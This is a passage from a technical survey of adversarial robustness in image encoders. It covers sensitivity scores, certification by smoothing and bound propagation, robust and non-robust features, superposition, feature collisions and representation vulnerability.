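Very high scores were a better warning. The ImageNet encoder scored 1.27 on ImageNet and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, where robust accuracy was zero. Nern and colleagues recommend comparing the score on unlabelled images from the new task with the score on the pretraining data, and treating a much higher score as a warning. They attribute the increase to the difference between the two kinds of image. In a more controlled test, they blurred CIFAR-100 images with increasing severity. The CIFAR-100 encoder's score rose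 from 0.84 to 1.20, and robust accuracy fell from 46.8% to 35.5%.

Image size also affected robust accuracy. The ImageNet encoder received CIFAR-10 images enlarged from 32 to 256 pixels a side, which gives an attacker 64 times as many pixels to alter. When Nern and colleagues enlarged them only to 128 pixels a side, robust accuracy rose from 16% to 57%, even though the score fell only from 15.7 to 12.7. Clean accuracy dropped to 86%, and the share of images that met the margin condition rose only from 0.1% to 0.2%.

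### After fine-tuning

Developers often also train the encoder on the new task. Nern and colleagues compared linear probing with full fine-tuning and with a two-stage method that fits a probe and then fine-tunes everything. The table gives robust accuracy, with the resulting encoder's sensitivity score in brackets.

| Encoder and task | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning | Probe, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
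| CIFAR-100, on CIFAR-10 | 42.2% (0.98) | 3.9% (8.93) | 1.4% (6.44) |
| CIFAR-100, on Fashion-MNIST | 56.2% (2.11) | 40% (6.68) | 36% (4.27) |
| CIFAR-100, on Intel Image | 56.8% (1.05) | 7.5% (6.86) | 27.1% (3.02) |
| ImageNet, on CIFAR-10 | 15.8% (15.7) | 38.4% (12.6) | 44.5% (9.8) |
| ImageNet, on Fashion-MNIST | 0% (53.2) | 63.5% (9.0) | 73.9% (5.1) |
| ImageNet, on Intel Image | 85.3% (2.7) | 85.8% (3.8) | 85.9% (3.9) |

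Fine-tuning removed most of the CIFAR-100 encoder's robustness on CIFAR-10, but it more than doubled the ImageNet encoder's robust accuracy on the same task. The score before fine-tuning did not predict the robust accuracy afterwards. The theorems still hold for the fine-tuned encoder with its new score, but nobody can compute that score in advance. Nern and colleagues suggest that a high initial score may instead indicate when fine-tuning is the better choice. The two cases with very high scores fit this suggestion, but two cases are weak evidence.

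### From measured movement to certified movement

Both theorems require an upper bound on the feature movement, but PGD gives only a lower bound. An image can therefore appear to meet the margin condition when a better attack would show that it doesn't. Guarantees for downstream classifiers require a certificate, which is a proven upper bound on the movement. Nern and colleagues suggest deriving these guarantees from attacks on the encoder, but attacks can't provide that bound.

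*REaaS* (Qu, Jia and Gong, 2023) computes such a limit for an encoder that a company hosts online. The client trains a private downstream classifier and calculates how far the features of a test image can move before the prediction might change. For a linear probe this distance is the smallest margin ratio, but other certification methods can handle nonlinear classifiers, which Nern and colleagues' theorems do not cover. The client sends the image and the distance to the server, which searches for the largest input budget at which the features provably stay within that distance. The search uses CROWN, a method that encloses each output of a network between two linear functions of the input. The resulting bound combines the worst case for each feature, but a single perturbation may not be able to produce all of these at once, so the certified budget is usually smaller than the true one.

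How much a client can certify depends heavily on how the company trained the encoder. In one test, Qu and colleagues trained encoders on Tiny-ImageNet and downstream classifiers on photographs of house numbers. The average certified radius, measured in Euclidean distance, was 0.011 for an ordinary encoder and only 0.014 for an adversarially trained one, but 0.275 for an encoder trained with a penalty on the product of its layers' spectral norms. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, so the product limits how much the whole encoder can stretch a perturbation.

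### Center smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids the layer-by-layer calculation. It adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times and combines the outputs, most simply by averaging them. The noise limits how quickly the combined output can change. For features of length 1, *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (Pautov, Kuznetsova et al., 2022) proves that the average moves at most √(2/π)/σ ≈ 0.8/σ times as far as the input, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With σ = 1, an image whose averaged features lie 0.2 from the nearest class boundary keeps its label under any perturbation of Euclidean length below 0.25.

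In *Center Smoothing*, Kumar and Goldstein (2021) compute the features of many noisy copies of x, find the smallest ball that contains at least half of them, and use its centre ḡ(x) as the output. This method does not need features of limited length, because a few extreme outputs do not move the centre, though they could shift an average a long way.

The guarantee follows from an overlap argument. Suppose a ball of radius R around ḡ(x) contains more than half of the noisy features of every x′ within ε of x. By definition, ḡ(x′) is the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy features of x′, so that ball has radius at most R. The two balls' shares of the noisy features of x′ add up to more than 100%, so the balls must overlap. By the triangle inequality, ḡ(x) and ḡ(x′) are at most 2R apart.

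To find R, Kumar and Goldstein use a standard fact about Gaussian noise. If the features of a noisy copy of x fall in some region with probability p, those of a noisy copy of x′ fall there with probability at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For the ball to keep half of the features after the attack, it must contain a share Φ(ε/σ) of them beforehand. This is 84% when ε = σ and 98% when ε = 2σ. R is therefore the distance from ḡ(x) within which that share of the sampled features lies, plus a small allowance for sampling error.

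The smallest ball is hard to compute exactly, so Kumar and Goldstein centre the ball on the sampled point with the smallest median distance to the others, which raises the limit from 2R to 3R. By default they draw 10,000 samples to find the centre and a million to find R, and the certificate holds with 99% probability. Each input took one to three minutes. They tested the method on face detection, image generation and image reconstruction. Petrov and Kwiatkowska later used it to compare pretrained encoders.

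Combining center smoothing with the margin condition gives a certificate for a classifier. A developer would fit a linear probe to the smoothed features and compute the smallest margin ratio for each test image. If the certified movement 3R is below this ratio, no perturbation within ε can change the prediction. For a ratio of 2.0, this requires R to be below about 0.67. The certificate applies to the probe on the smoothed encoder, not to a probe on the original g.

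Center smoothing's guarantee, as Kumar and Goldstein present it, also covers only perturbations whose Euclidean length is within a set budget. The largest budget in their CIFAR-10 experiments was 1.0, but changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.74.

### Certificates for vision-language encoders

Recent work applies smoothing to the encoders of multimodal models, which pass the features of an image to a language model. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, average the features over Gaussian noise and certify the direction of the result. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, is 1 when they point the same way. Let c be the average cosine similarity between the features of x and those of its noisy copies, and let S = (1 + c)/2. For every x′ within a Euclidean distance ε of x, the smoothed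 features of x′ have a cosine similarity to the clean features of x of at least

2Φ( Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ ) − 1,

provided that this number is positive. With c = 0.9, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, the guaranteed similarity is 0.75.

The outputs of standard encoders change too much under noise for this bound to be very useful. With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, Xia and colleagues could guarantee a similarity above 0.5 for only 2.6% of images with CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions. When they added a small denoising network before CLIP and a correction network after it, leaving CLIP itself unchanged, the share rose to 94.3%.

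Xia and colleagues certify predictions with a version of the margin condition for features of length 1. Each class or caption k has a reference vector t_k, also of length 1, and the model chooses the one most similar to the image's features. Let m be the smallest margin ratio, with the reference vectors as the weights. The prediction is safe as long as the cosine similarity between the image's original and perturbed features stays above √(1 − m²). Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.9 to its own class and 0.1 to a rival, and the two reference vectors are at right angles. Then m is 0.57 and the threshold is 0.82. For two near-synonymous captions with similarities of 0.30 and 0.25 to the image and 0.8 to each other, m is 0.08 and the threshold is 0.997.

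In the experiments, how many predictions could be certified depended heavily on the margin. With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.5, the method certified correct predictions for 72.6% of images in a 50-class subset of ImageNet. When the same CLIP encoder had to pick a photograph's caption from many similar ones, the method certified only 3.6%, although clean accuracy was 56.1%. On the ImageNet task, ordinary randomized smoothing of the whole classifier certified 73.3%, so certifying the features first lowered the result by only 0.7 percentage points. The comparison may slightly favour the new method, because Xia and colleagues describe a correction for sampling error only for ordinary smoothing.

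These certificates cover only the encoder, or the encoder with a simple classifier on top. Xia and colleagues also attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B, a multimodal model, with changes of up to 16/255 per pixel. Under one of the attacks, smoothing raised its accuracy on an image classification task from 8.2% to 84.8%. This improvement was measured but not proven. On a 224 × 224 colour image, pixel changes of this size can have a Euclidean length of about 24, far beyond the certified radii. A 2026 survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, describes certifying the full chain from image to generated text as still challenging.

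### Features that can move any distance

All the guarantees so far require the features to move only a limited distance. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) drops this requirement and instead limits the directions in which the features can move. In its model, a small change to the input lets the attacker move the features any distance, but only within a random low-dimensional subspace. In the simplest case, the subspace is a random line through g(x), and the attacker, who knows the line and the classifier, can move the features to any point on it.

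Balcan and colleagues prove that if a classifier must always give an answer, this attack succeeds with significant probability on at least one class, however well the encoder separates the classes. If a plane divides two classes, almost every line through any point crosses it, so the attacker nearly always succeeds. A curved boundary can make the attack succeed less often, but it cannot protect every class. If g(x) is moved to a random point in an enormous ball around it, the label there hardly depends on the starting point, because the balls around any two examples overlap almost completely. At least one class covers no more than about half of such a ball, so examples of that class change label about half the time or more.

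Allowing the classifier to abstain removes this weakness. Balcan and colleagues use a nearest-neighbour classifier that gives the label of the closest training example if it lies within a distance τ, and otherwise abstains. To cause an error, the attacker's line must pass within τ of a training example from another class. If that example is a distance D away, the probability that the line passes this close is at most (τ/D)ⁿ⁻¹ in n dimensions. With τ/D = 1/2 and 64 features, this is about one in 10¹⁹, so the attacker has almost no chance even if there are millions of training examples. A smaller τ makes errors rarer, but the classifier abstains more often on ordinary images. Balcan and colleagues give a method for choosing τ from data with provable guarantees.

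The model's weak point is its assumption that features move in a random direction. Balcan and colleagues call this an abstraction and extend their guarantees to directions that are not completely random, but real attackers have more control than that. The impersonation attacks of Petrov and Kwiatkowska, for instance, tried to match the features of a particular image. An attacker who can bring the features within τ of such a target defeats the nearest-neighbour rule. Even an attacker limited to random directions can make the classifier abstain, which may be enough to cause harm if the system has to act on every input.

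## Definitions that use the labels: robustly useful features and feature collisions

A feature that moves a long way under attack does no harm unless the movement changes what a classifier can infer about the label. Definitions that use the labels can count only the harmful movement. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed such a definition for single features. They consider two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1, and call any function f from inputs to real numbers a feature. They shift and scale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1, which excludes constants and cancels any rescaling. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

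E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ,

which means that it correlates with the label. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if the correlation survives the worst perturbation of each input:

E[ min y · f(x′) ] ≥ γ,

where the minimum runs over all x′ within ε of x. A useful, non-robust feature is one whose correlation with the label is positive on clean inputs and negative under attack.

*Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which each input consists of seven numbers. Each number independently has the same sign as the label 80% of the time. Three have size 1 and four have size 0.01. After scaling, all seven are equally useful, each with a correlation of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 with the label. An attacker who can change every number by 0.02 reduces this to 0.58 for the large numbers and −1.4 for the small ones. A majority vote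 of all seven signs is right for 96.7% of clean inputs but for no attacked inputs, because the attacker can give all four small numbers the wrong sign. A vote of the three large numbers is right 89.6% of the time, with or without an attack. Training only for clean accuracy therefore favours the seven-number vote, which fails under attack.

If f takes only the values 1 and −1, it is a classifier, and y · f(x) is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a mistake. The expected value of y · f(x) under attack is then 1 − 2·AdvRisk. Real-valued features have no such simple link to the error rate, because a few large values can dominate the average.

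### From single features to whole representations

Judging an encoder's features one at a time can be misleading. Suppose s is a robustly useful feature and n is noise that an attacker can change freely. An encoder that outputs s + n and s − n has two non-robust features, but a linear probe that adds them recovers 2s and is robust. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their definition and credit Gabriel Goh with pointing out that a useful, non-robust feature may be only a mixture of a robust feature and a useless one.

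Wang and colleagues extend the definition to a whole representation. An encoder g is γ-robustly useful if some downstream classifier h, with real-valued output, satisfies

E[ min y · h(g(x′)) ] ≥ γ.

In the example with s and n, the sum of the two outputs is such an h. Wang and colleagues do not fix the scale of h, so multiplying its output by 1,000 raises any positive γ. But if h must stay between −1 and 1, the largest possible γ is 1 − 2R, where R is the lowest adversarial risk of any classifier on these features. The definition then measures the limit that the encoder imposes.

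The definition requires only that some h exists, so an encoder that returns its input unchanged counts as maximally robust, even though h is then the whole model. Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, instead keep the weights of a trained linear output layer fixed. They score a feature by its worst-case agreement with the label through those weights, and prove a lower bound on the score. The bound falls as the encoder's Lipschitz constant rises, so it depends on how far the features can move. To improve a trained model, they keep only the directions u in feature space that rank highest by λ(β_c · u)², where β_c is the weight vector for class c and λ is the mean square of the features along u. This favours directions in which the features are large and which the classifier uses. However, the score applies to one trained classifier, so it can't be used to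 determine whether a different h would do better or worse.

### Training on mislabelled images

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features carry real information about the label or are accidents of a particular network. They took a conventionally trained ResNet-50 and chose a wrong target class for each training image, either at random or by shifting every class to the next one. They then used PGD to perturb each image until the network assigned it to the target class, and relabelled it with that class. On CIFAR-10, the perturbation had a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, or about two brightness steps per pixel value on average. To a person, the resulting dataset looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels.

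A new network trained on these images, and tested on the original, correctly labelled test set, did far better than chance.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet (nine classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, targets by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule gives the stricter test because it labels every dog in the training set as the next class. A network that learned the visible shape of a dog would therefore misclassify the dogs in the test set. A network that classifies them correctly can only have learned to do so from the perturbations.

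In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. For each training image x, they altered an unrelated image until an adversarially trained encoder gave it nearly the same features as x, then gave the altered image x's label. As a control, they repeated this with a conventionally trained encoder. The table shows accuracy on the original test set, with perturbation budgets measured in Euclidean distance.

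| Training | Clean | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Conventional, images matched to robust features | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Conventional, images matched to ordinary features | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Conventional training produced a partly robust network when only the data was changed. Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 steps, lowered its accuracy by no more than two percentage points. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that vulnerability is partly a property of the dataset. They do not claim that all adversarial examples arise this way. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer between networks and cannot be used to train a working classifier.

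### Are non-robust features separate from robust ones?

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose, and are therefore entangled with the robust features. They dispute the idea, which readers might take from the mislabelled dataset, that an image contains two layers of information, one visible and robust, the other invisible and fragile.

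To test this, they trained networks on mislabelled images, as Ilyas and colleagues did, so that only non-robust features were useful in training. They then tested the networks on images matched to the features of an adversarially trained encoder, in which only robust features should be useful. If robust and non-robust features were independent, a network trained with random targets should score at chance, and one trained with the fixed rule should score below chance.

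On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, networks trained with random targets scored 21% to 23%. Some of this could come from a slight correlation between robust features and the new labels, which Goh calls robust feature leakage. The fixed rule controls for leakage by making robust features point to the wrong class, and networks trained with it scored 11% to 14%, barely above chance. The result was clearer on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where the fixed rule gave 22% to 24% and chance is 11%. However, the test depends on the matched images containing no non-robust patterns, and an encoder trained against one budget may not remove all of them.

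The definition of Ilyas and colleagues still holds under entanglement, because the whisker detector is still a useful, non-robust feature. But entanglement makes it less plausible that a developer could delete the non-robust part of an image without changing the rest.

### Features that share directions

Another account traces vulnerability to the way networks store information. In this literature, a feature is a concept that a layer represents as a direction in its activation space. A layer can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if their directions are not all at right angles, an arrangement called superposition. The cost is interference. If concept i is active with strength aᵢ and has the unit direction vᵢ, then reading off concept j gives

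aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i ≠ j.

On ordinary inputs few concepts are active, so the sum stays small, but an attacker can make many small terms add up. For example, if 100 concepts each overlap with the target by 0.1, raising each of them by only 0.1 raises the reading of the target by 1.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature was zero. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and average interference was about twice as high in the non-robust networks as in the robust ones.

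Their evidence from a real network, ResNet18, is indirect. They trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. In the last group of layers, PGD images also activated 2.8 times as many dictionary directions as clean images. But a network that represents fewer concepts would also be easier to reconstruct. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that nobody can yet control superposition directly in real networks, so they cannot measure how much of the vulnerability it causes.

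Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derive the attack itself. In their simplest network, a matrix W_e compresses the input and each class c has a weight vector w_c. The perturbation of fixed Euclidean length that best raises the score of class k over class j is proportional to

W_eᵀ (w_k − w_j).

Perturbations found by PGD had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. When the compressed layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. But Stevinson and colleagues recompute the true label after each perturbation, so an attack that changes the correct answer doesn't count as a success, although it would under the usual adversarial risk.

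They found similar structure in vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output. On CIFAR-10, the overlaps between class vectors predicted how an attack would affect the scores of uninvolved classes, with a correlation of 0.89 for a two-dimensional layer and 0.16 for a ten-dimensional one. This shows that attacks exploit large overlaps. It doesn't show that the network with the wider layer is robust, and Stevinson and colleagues say superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

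The two accounts disagree about where fragility comes from. For Ilyas and colleagues, a pattern in the data is robust or not, given the attacker's budget. For Stevinson and colleagues, the same pattern could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with those that matter for the decision. The experiment with altered training images is consistent with both accounts. It seems to favour the first because only the data changed, but changing the data could have worked by changing how the network arranges its features. Stevinson and colleagues found that correlations in the data determine this arrangement. When the correlations were strong, networks trained from different random seeds arranged their features almost identically, and 98% of attacks transferred between them, compared with 5% for uncorrelated data.

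### Feature collisions and the conflict graph

An encoder g limits every classifier built on it when inputs with different labels can be perturbed to have the same features. In *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023) calculate this limit exactly for two classes and a finite set of examples. Two examples u and v with different labels conflict if there are points ũ within ε of u and ṽ within ε of v such that g(ũ) = g(ṽ). This condition, called a feature collision, is stricter than the one behind Petrov and Kwiatkowska's overlap risk.

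A downstream classifier must treat ũ and ṽ alike. Suppose it assigns the first class a probability p at that vector and the second class 1 − p. Let q_u be the lowest probability that the classifier gives to the correct label of u anywhere within the budget, and define q_v likewise. Then q_u ≤ p and q_v ≤ 1 − p, so

q_u + q_v ≤ 1.

The conflict graph has one vertex per example and an edge for each conflicting pair, and each edge imposes one such inequality. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that these inequalities are the only restrictions. For any values of q between 0 and 1 that satisfy them, they construct a classifier that achieves those values. At each feature vector z, the classifier assigns the first class a probability equal to the largest q among the first-class examples that the attacker can move to z, so each of those examples gets at least its own q. A second-class example v that reaches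 z gets 1 minus that largest q, which is at least q_v because every first-class example that can reach z conflicts with v.

A linear program therefore gives the lowest possible adversarial risk by minimizing the average of 1 − q_v over all examples, with q subject to the inequalities. Because every edge joins examples from different classes, some optimal solution has only zeros and ones, so an optimal classifier leaves some examples entirely unprotected and protects the rest. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) had already used this zero-one property for conflicts between the inputs themselves.

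Suppose each class has three examples, a1, a2, a3 and b1, b2, b3, with conflicts a1–b1, a1–b2 and a2–b2. The conflicts a1–b1 and a2–b2 form a matching, which is a set of conflicts with no example in common, and no larger matching exists here. Any classifier must lose at least one example from each of these two pairs, so it loses at least two of the six. A classifier that outputs "b" at every feature vector an attacked b-example can reach, and "a" everywhere else, loses only a1 and a2. The lowest adversarial risk is therefore 2/6, or 33%. In general, when all examples have equal weight, the smallest number of losses equals the size of the largest matching.

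The same inequalities give a lower bound on cross-entropy. Here the best values of q are 1/2 for the four examples with conflicts and 1 for the other two, so the average loss is at least 4 × 0.693/6 ≈ 0.46. The bound cannot exceed 0.693, the loss from giving each class a probability of 1/2 on every example.

### Finding collisions

For each pair of examples, Bhagoji and colleagues look for the smallest budget at which the two collide. Without an encoder, this budget is half the distance between the examples, since the attacker can move both to the midpoint. An encoder that discards information can lower this budget but cannot raise it.

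For a linear layer g(x) = Lx + k, the best attack gives both examples the features of their midpoint. With a Euclidean budget the smallest sufficient ε is

½ ‖Vᵀ(v − u)‖,

where the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the input directions to which L responds. Any difference in other directions costs the attacker nothing. Suppose L keeps only the first of two coordinates. The points (0, 0) and (2, 6) are 6.3 apart, so without the layer a collision needs a budget of about 3.2. After the layer, a budget of 1 is enough.

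ReLU layers, which replace negative values with zero, make the problem harder. For a fixed choice of which units are active, the network is linear, and standard software can find the smallest budget by solving a convex program. But the number of such choices grows exponentially with the number of units. Bhagoji and colleagues start with the units that are active at the midpoint, solve the program, and check whether switching a unit on or off could reduce the budget further. If so, they switch it and solve again. The search always ends, but it may stop at a local minimum. They also tried a modified version of Auto-PGD, a stronger form of PGD, but it was far less effective at finding collisions.

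Their two-dimensional illustration shows that a ReLU layer can reduce the budget needed for a collision. The points (1, 4) and (9, −5) are about 12 apart, so without the layer an attacker needs a budget of about 6.0 to make them collide. With the layer, a budget of 5 is enough, because the layer maps every negative second coordinate to zero. The attacker can move the first point to (4, 0) and the second to (4, −5), each a distance of 5, and both then have the features (4, 0).

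A search that misses collisions produces a graph with too few edges, and so too few restrictions on q. The calculated minimum risk can therefore be too low but not too high. If the search had missed a2–b2 in the example with six points, the largest matching would have had one edge, and the bound would have been 1/6 instead of 2/6. That bound would still have been correct, because every classifier loses at least one of the six points. Under the margin condition, by contrast, a missed attack can make a fragile classifier look certified.

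### Results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to two-class problems from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, using fully connected and convolutional networks and Euclidean perturbation budgets from 2 to 6. They split each network after successive layers and calculated the lowest cross-entropy that any classifier on that layer's output could achieve under attack.

In the fully connected networks, the first linear layer raised the bound above its value for raw images, and the first ReLU layer raised it much further. The second linear layer added little, but the second ReLU layer had a measurable effect, especially in conventionally trained networks. Halving or quartering the width of the layers made the features less robust. The first linear layer of the convolutional network didn't reduce robustness, because it has more outputs than inputs. Bhagoji and colleagues conclude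 that layers that reduce the effective dimension of their input reduce robustness the most. This is consistent with the superposition account, in which too few dimensions force features to interfere, but the bound counts only exact collisions and doesn't show whether interference caused them.

Adversarially trained networks had more robust features than conventional ones at every layer studied. Larger training budgets generally made features more robust, with diminishing returns, but some layers were less robust with a large budget than with a smaller one. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that uses the network's own predictions as targets, gave a noticeably less robust first linear layer than standard adversarial training, but the difference had largely disappeared by the second ReLU layer.

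In the 2021 analysis by Bhagoji and colleagues, the bound rises above zero only at large budgets: about 3 for raw images of 3s and 7s from MNIST, and about 4 for a pair of CIFAR-10 classes. The CIFAR-10 figure is about eight times the budget at which the conventional network of Ilyas and colleagues had an accuracy of 0%. Conflicts between the training images themselves therefore do not explain why ordinary CIFAR-10 networks fail at small budgets.

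A low bound also doesn't guarantee robustness on new images, because the calculation uses a finite training set and allows h to be any function, including one that memorizes the examples. Bhagoji and colleagues found in 2021 that the bound on raw images rises as the sample grows, because more examples conflict. In synthetic data, the gap between the bound for a sample and the true value for the whole distribution widened with the number of dimensions.

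The method also treats nearly equal features as perfectly distinguishable. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small positive number instead of replacing them with zero. As Bhagoji and colleagues note, it creates no new collisions, because it never maps two values to the same output. If that number were one millionth, the layer would be almost identical to an ordinary ReLU layer, yet all the collisions the ReLU had added would vanish from the graph. A classifier could exploit the difference only by amplifying it a millionfold, so the bound can be far below the risk of any classifier that a developer would train. The method also cannot yet handle attention layers, which excludes transformers, and it would need to be much faster for encoders of the size used on ImageNet.

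### Robust usefulness and collisions on the five tests

Constant features fail under both approaches. A constant has no variance, so it does not meet Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a feature. In the conflict graph, a constant encoder makes every pair of differently labelled examples conflict even at ε = 0, so the lowest possible risk for two equally common classes is 50%.

Rescaling the features affects neither robust usefulness nor collisions. The definition of robustly useful features fixes the variance of each feature. Any reversible transformation of the features preserves collisions, because two vectors are equal after the transformation exactly when they were equal before. Such transformations include the unequal rescaling that distorts the label-free measures of Petrov and Kwiatkowska.

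The approaches differ more in what they can prove. Finding a robustly useful classifier on top of g shows that the encoder permits robustness, but failing to find one doesn't show that none exists. An estimate of the best achievable γ can be too low because the search missed a better classifier, or too high because a gradient attack missed the worst case. The collision bound applies to every possible h, and missed collisions can only make it too optimistic. Proving that a robust h exists would require showing that the pairs without a known collision cannot collide. The formula for linear layers does this, but the local search for ReLU networks does not.

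Both approaches need labels, so each result applies to one task. If an attacker can make a 3 and a 7 collide, every classifier that identifies digits must misclassify at least one of them under attack, but the collision doesn't force an error in a classifier that separates odd from even digits, since both are odd. However, the smallest budget at which two images collide depends only on the encoder, so someone who had calculated it for every pair of images could build the conflict graph for a new two-class task once the labels were known.

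## Representation vulnerability: the loss of mutual information under the worst input shift

Definitions that use labels give a result for one task at a time. Zhu and colleagues instead measure how much information about the input the features keep under attack, whatever the task. They define the representation vulnerability (RV) of an encoder g at budget ε as

RV_ε(g) = sup [ I(X; g(X)) − I(X′; g(X′)) ],

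where "sup" means the largest value, or the limit of ever larger values, over all distributions of X′ in the ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius ε around the distribution of X. The attacker has no influence on the first term, so RV is the ordinary mutual information minus the worst-case mutual information, which is the smallest value of I(X′; g(X′)) over the ball. An encoder is (ε, τ)-robust if RV_ε(g) ≤ τ. Here ε is a distance between inputs and τ is an amount of information, in bits or nats. RV cannot be negative, because the attacker may leave the inputs alone. It also cannot exceed I(X; g(X)), because mutual information is never below zero.

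Suppose X takes the values 0, 1, 10 and 11 with equal probability, and ε = 0.5. An encoder that returns its input unchanged carries 2 bits. The attacker can move 0 and 1 to 0.5, and 10 and 11 to 10.5, which leaves two equally likely values and 1 bit. The two pairs are too far apart to merge, so RV is 1 bit. A second encoder, which outputs only whether its input exceeds 5, carries 1 bit with or without the attack, so its RV is zero. The worst-case mutual information is 1 bit for both encoders. The first has the higher RV only because it also keeps information that the attack can destroy, which a downstream classifier can ignore. The general lower bound on adversarial risk therefore depends on the worst-case mutual information and not on RV alone.

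The second term of the definition is the mutual information between the features and the perturbed input X′, rather than the original X. An attacker with a budget large enough to turn every cat picture into one of the dog pictures, and vice versa, could leave the distribution of inputs unchanged. The mutual information would then stay the same, even though a previously perfect classifier would be wrong every time. When the features are discrete and g is deterministic, I(X′; g(X′)) is the entropy of the features. The attacker minimizes it by making the features as predictable as possible, which is a different aim from causing errors.

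Some later papers write the definition differently. *Learning Robust and Privacy-Preserving Representations via Information Theory* (Zhang, Noorbakhsh and colleagues, 2024), for example, takes the maximum over perturbed inputs x′ in a ball around x. A single image has no mutual information with its features, so this makes sense only if x′ stands for a rule that assigns a perturbed version to every input. The ∞-Wasserstein ball also allows the attacker to split the probability of one input among several perturbed versions. For discrete features, splitting never helps the attacker, because a mixture of two attacks leaves the features at least as uncertain as the two attacks do on average.

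### Labels, scale and distance

No label appears in the definition, so a developer can in principle calculate RV before anyone has chosen a task.

Rescaling the features has no effect either. By the data-processing inequality, dividing every feature by 100 cannot add information, and neither can multiplying by 100 to undo the division, so the division loses none. The same argument applies to every reversible transformation. The drawback, as with the conflict graph of Bhagoji and colleagues, is that nearly equal features count as perfectly distinguishable.

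The definition also works with any distance between inputs. Zhu and colleagues point out that the ∞-Wasserstein ball uses whatever metric defines the adversarial examples, including any ℓp distance. They contrast this with Fisher information, an earlier measure that captures only average sensitivity to very small changes.

Choosing a suitable distance can still be hard. *Unsupervised Adversarially Robust Representation Learning on Graphs* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) applies the definition to networks, such as papers linked by citations. An attacker can add or remove links as well as alter the numbers attached to each paper, and the two kinds of change differ in size by orders of magnitude. Xu and colleagues found no single distance that measured both fairly, so they set separate limits on how many links an attacker could alter and how much any number could change.

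Xu and colleagues also note that the "most robust" encoder by this definition is one with constant output. Its output carries no information about the input, so an input shift cannot reduce that information. RV therefore fails the first of the five tests unless one also requires the ordinary mutual information to be high.

### One bit from two Gaussian classes

Zhu and colleagues prove a direct link between RV and the adversarial gap in one simple model. The labels +1 and −1 are equally likely. Inputs with label y follow a Gaussian distribution with mean yθ, and both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ. The encoder outputs a single bit,

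g(x) = sgn(w · x),

which records the side of a plane through the origin on which x lies. The vector w has length 1. A downstream classifier can output this bit or its opposite, but the theorem excludes classifiers that always give the same answer.

Since x determines g(x), the mutual information between X and g(X) equals the entropy of the bit, H(g(X)). The two classes mirror each other, so both outputs are equally likely and the entropy is 1 bit. A one-bit feature also avoids the infinite values that mutual information can take for continuous features.

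By Hölder's inequality, an attacker who moves x by at most ε in the ℓp distance can change w · x by at most ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The attacker can always reach this limit. If w has unit Euclidean norm, the largest change is ε for the Euclidean distance. For the ℓ∞ distance, ‖w‖_q is the sum of the absolute weights, which can be as large as the square root of the number of pixel values. The result depends on the size of this change relative to the standard deviation of w · x within a class.

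The entropy of a bit is highest when both outputs are equally likely and falls as one becomes more common. The attacker therefore destroys the most information by pushing every input in the same direction, but causes the most errors by pushing each class towards the other. The table compares the two attacks when each class mean lies 1 standard deviation from the boundary and the attacker can shift inputs by 0.5 standard deviations.

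| Attack | Output +1 in class +1 | Output +1 in class −1 | Output +1 overall | Errors | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 15.9% | 50% | 15.9% | 1 bit |
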